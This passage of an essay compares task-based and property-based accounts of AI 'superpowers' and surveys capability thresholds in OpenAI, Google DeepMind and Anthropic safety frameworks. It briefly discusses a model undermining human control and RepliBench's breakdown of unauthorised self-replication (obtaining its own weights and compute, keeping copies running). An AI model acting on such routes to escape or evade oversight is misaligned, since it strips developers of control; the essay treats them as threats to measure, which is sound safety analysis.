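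Even so, the tests do not measure superpowers as Bostrom defined them, because a score cannot show how a system compares with everyone who would resist it. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* worried about a trading program good enough to collect trillions of dollars. Another replied that before that happened, governments would close the electronic markets and make buyers sign for their shares on paper at the trading floor. Both could be right, because the program could have that skill while its power still depended on how other people responded.

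Sorting by task also hides causes, because different advantages can produce the same result. Suppose a model's persuasion campaigns have become twice as effective. The model may understand people better, or it may now run ten times as many conversations and keep only the approaches that worked. The developer would have to change the model to address the first cause, but limiting how many accounts or copies one customer can run would be enough to address the second.

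Sorting by task also hides limits that several tasks share. All six superpowers need computing power, so a system that uses more of its machines for research has fewer left for hacking. Some of today's models overrate their own work, and a mind with that fault would choose bad plans, keep bad designs and approve bad changes to itself. Someone who scored the six tasks separately would count this one fault as three weaknesses. A list of properties makes shared causes easier to see. It explains, for example, why OpenAI's Ultrafast service sped up one model's programming, planning and conversation on the same day.

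The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, that a list of properties cannot show that the gains lead to power. Bostrom had argued that a small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans enormous power. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, which has a far smaller brain but gets along perfectly well.

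The discussion under the post suggests a partial answer. Bostrom attributes human success to brains that let us pass on culture, so that knowledge builds up over generations. One commenter suggested that storing and communicating information mattered more to this than general intelligence. If so, brain size was the wrong property to look at, and Davis's elephant is weak evidence about machines that can share what they learn. But another commenter thought that humans of 20,000 years ago were closer in their capabilities to chimpanzees than to people with modern technology, so better brains can take a very long time to bring power.

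*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds three different meanings of "intelligence" in the book: the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a quantity measurable along a single dimension, and skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The criticism is fair for chapter 6, where Bostrom drops the single scale and describes intelligence by task. Two chapters earlier, he described a system's intelligence rising at a rate, which requires a single quantity, and he never explains how to combine the six skills into one number. If a system became twice as good at hacking and no better at strategy, it is unclear how much more intelligent it would be.

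### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI companies have mostly followed the task approach. In their safety frameworks, they commit to stronger precautions once a model reaches a certain ability, and nearly all of these abilities are defined as tasks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reached the "high" level in self-improvement if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reached the "critical" level if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist, or if it cut the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of the 2024 time and kept up that pace for several months.

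Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also covered weapons, hacking and AI research. One threshold was the ability to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost. The framework added harmful manipulation, the ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high. OpenAI had tracked persuasion in its first framework, in 2023, but had dropped it from the 2025 version and left the problem to the company's other rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as of May 2025, had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

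Intelligence amplification is therefore in all three documents, and hacking has a threshold in two. Technology research is covered only where it would help someone build a weapon. Strategizing has no entry of its own, though DeepMind considered whether a model might understand its situation well enough to undermine human control. The companies sell economic productivity, and none of them set a threshold for it.

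The companies also use much lower standards of comparison than Bostrom did. They compare a model with a novice, a junior researcher or their own progress in an earlier year, never with the rest of the world combined. This makes sense for a warning system, because a warning that came only once a model could out-hack everyone else would come too late. A model far below the level of a superpower can also do great harm by teaching one malicious person something that experts already know.

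Some properties do enter these documents indirectly. DeepMind's condition about cost matters because a cheap researcher can be run in thousands of copies. OpenAI's framework listed "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a subject for further research, which treats copying as a task. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, breaks this task down into obtaining computing power, obtaining the model's own weights, installing them on the new machines and keeping the copy running. These steps are easy for an employee with the right password, but the tests measure whether the model can do them without permission, which draws on hacking and economic skills.

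### The return to properties

A few recent writers have gone back to the older kind of list. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from speed in their 2025 supplement, and Hinton's lectures concern a single property, the ability of machines to share what they learn. The fullest example is *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks people pay too much attention to how clever one AI will be and too little to the advantages AIs will have as a group. A company could copy its best engineer with everything that engineer has learned, or copy a whole team that already works well together. Copies of the chief executive could read every report, sit in every meeting and pool what they found. A company made of software could also duplicate a successful culture exactly, which human companies struggle to do when they open a second office.

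These are the advantages that Hanson and Shulman described, applied to businesses, and tests of a single model on a single task would miss nearly all of them. But they would be hard to turn into thresholds. The obvious measure is the number of workers a company's copies are equivalent to, but Epoch AI's estimate of that number for OpenAI had an enormous range.
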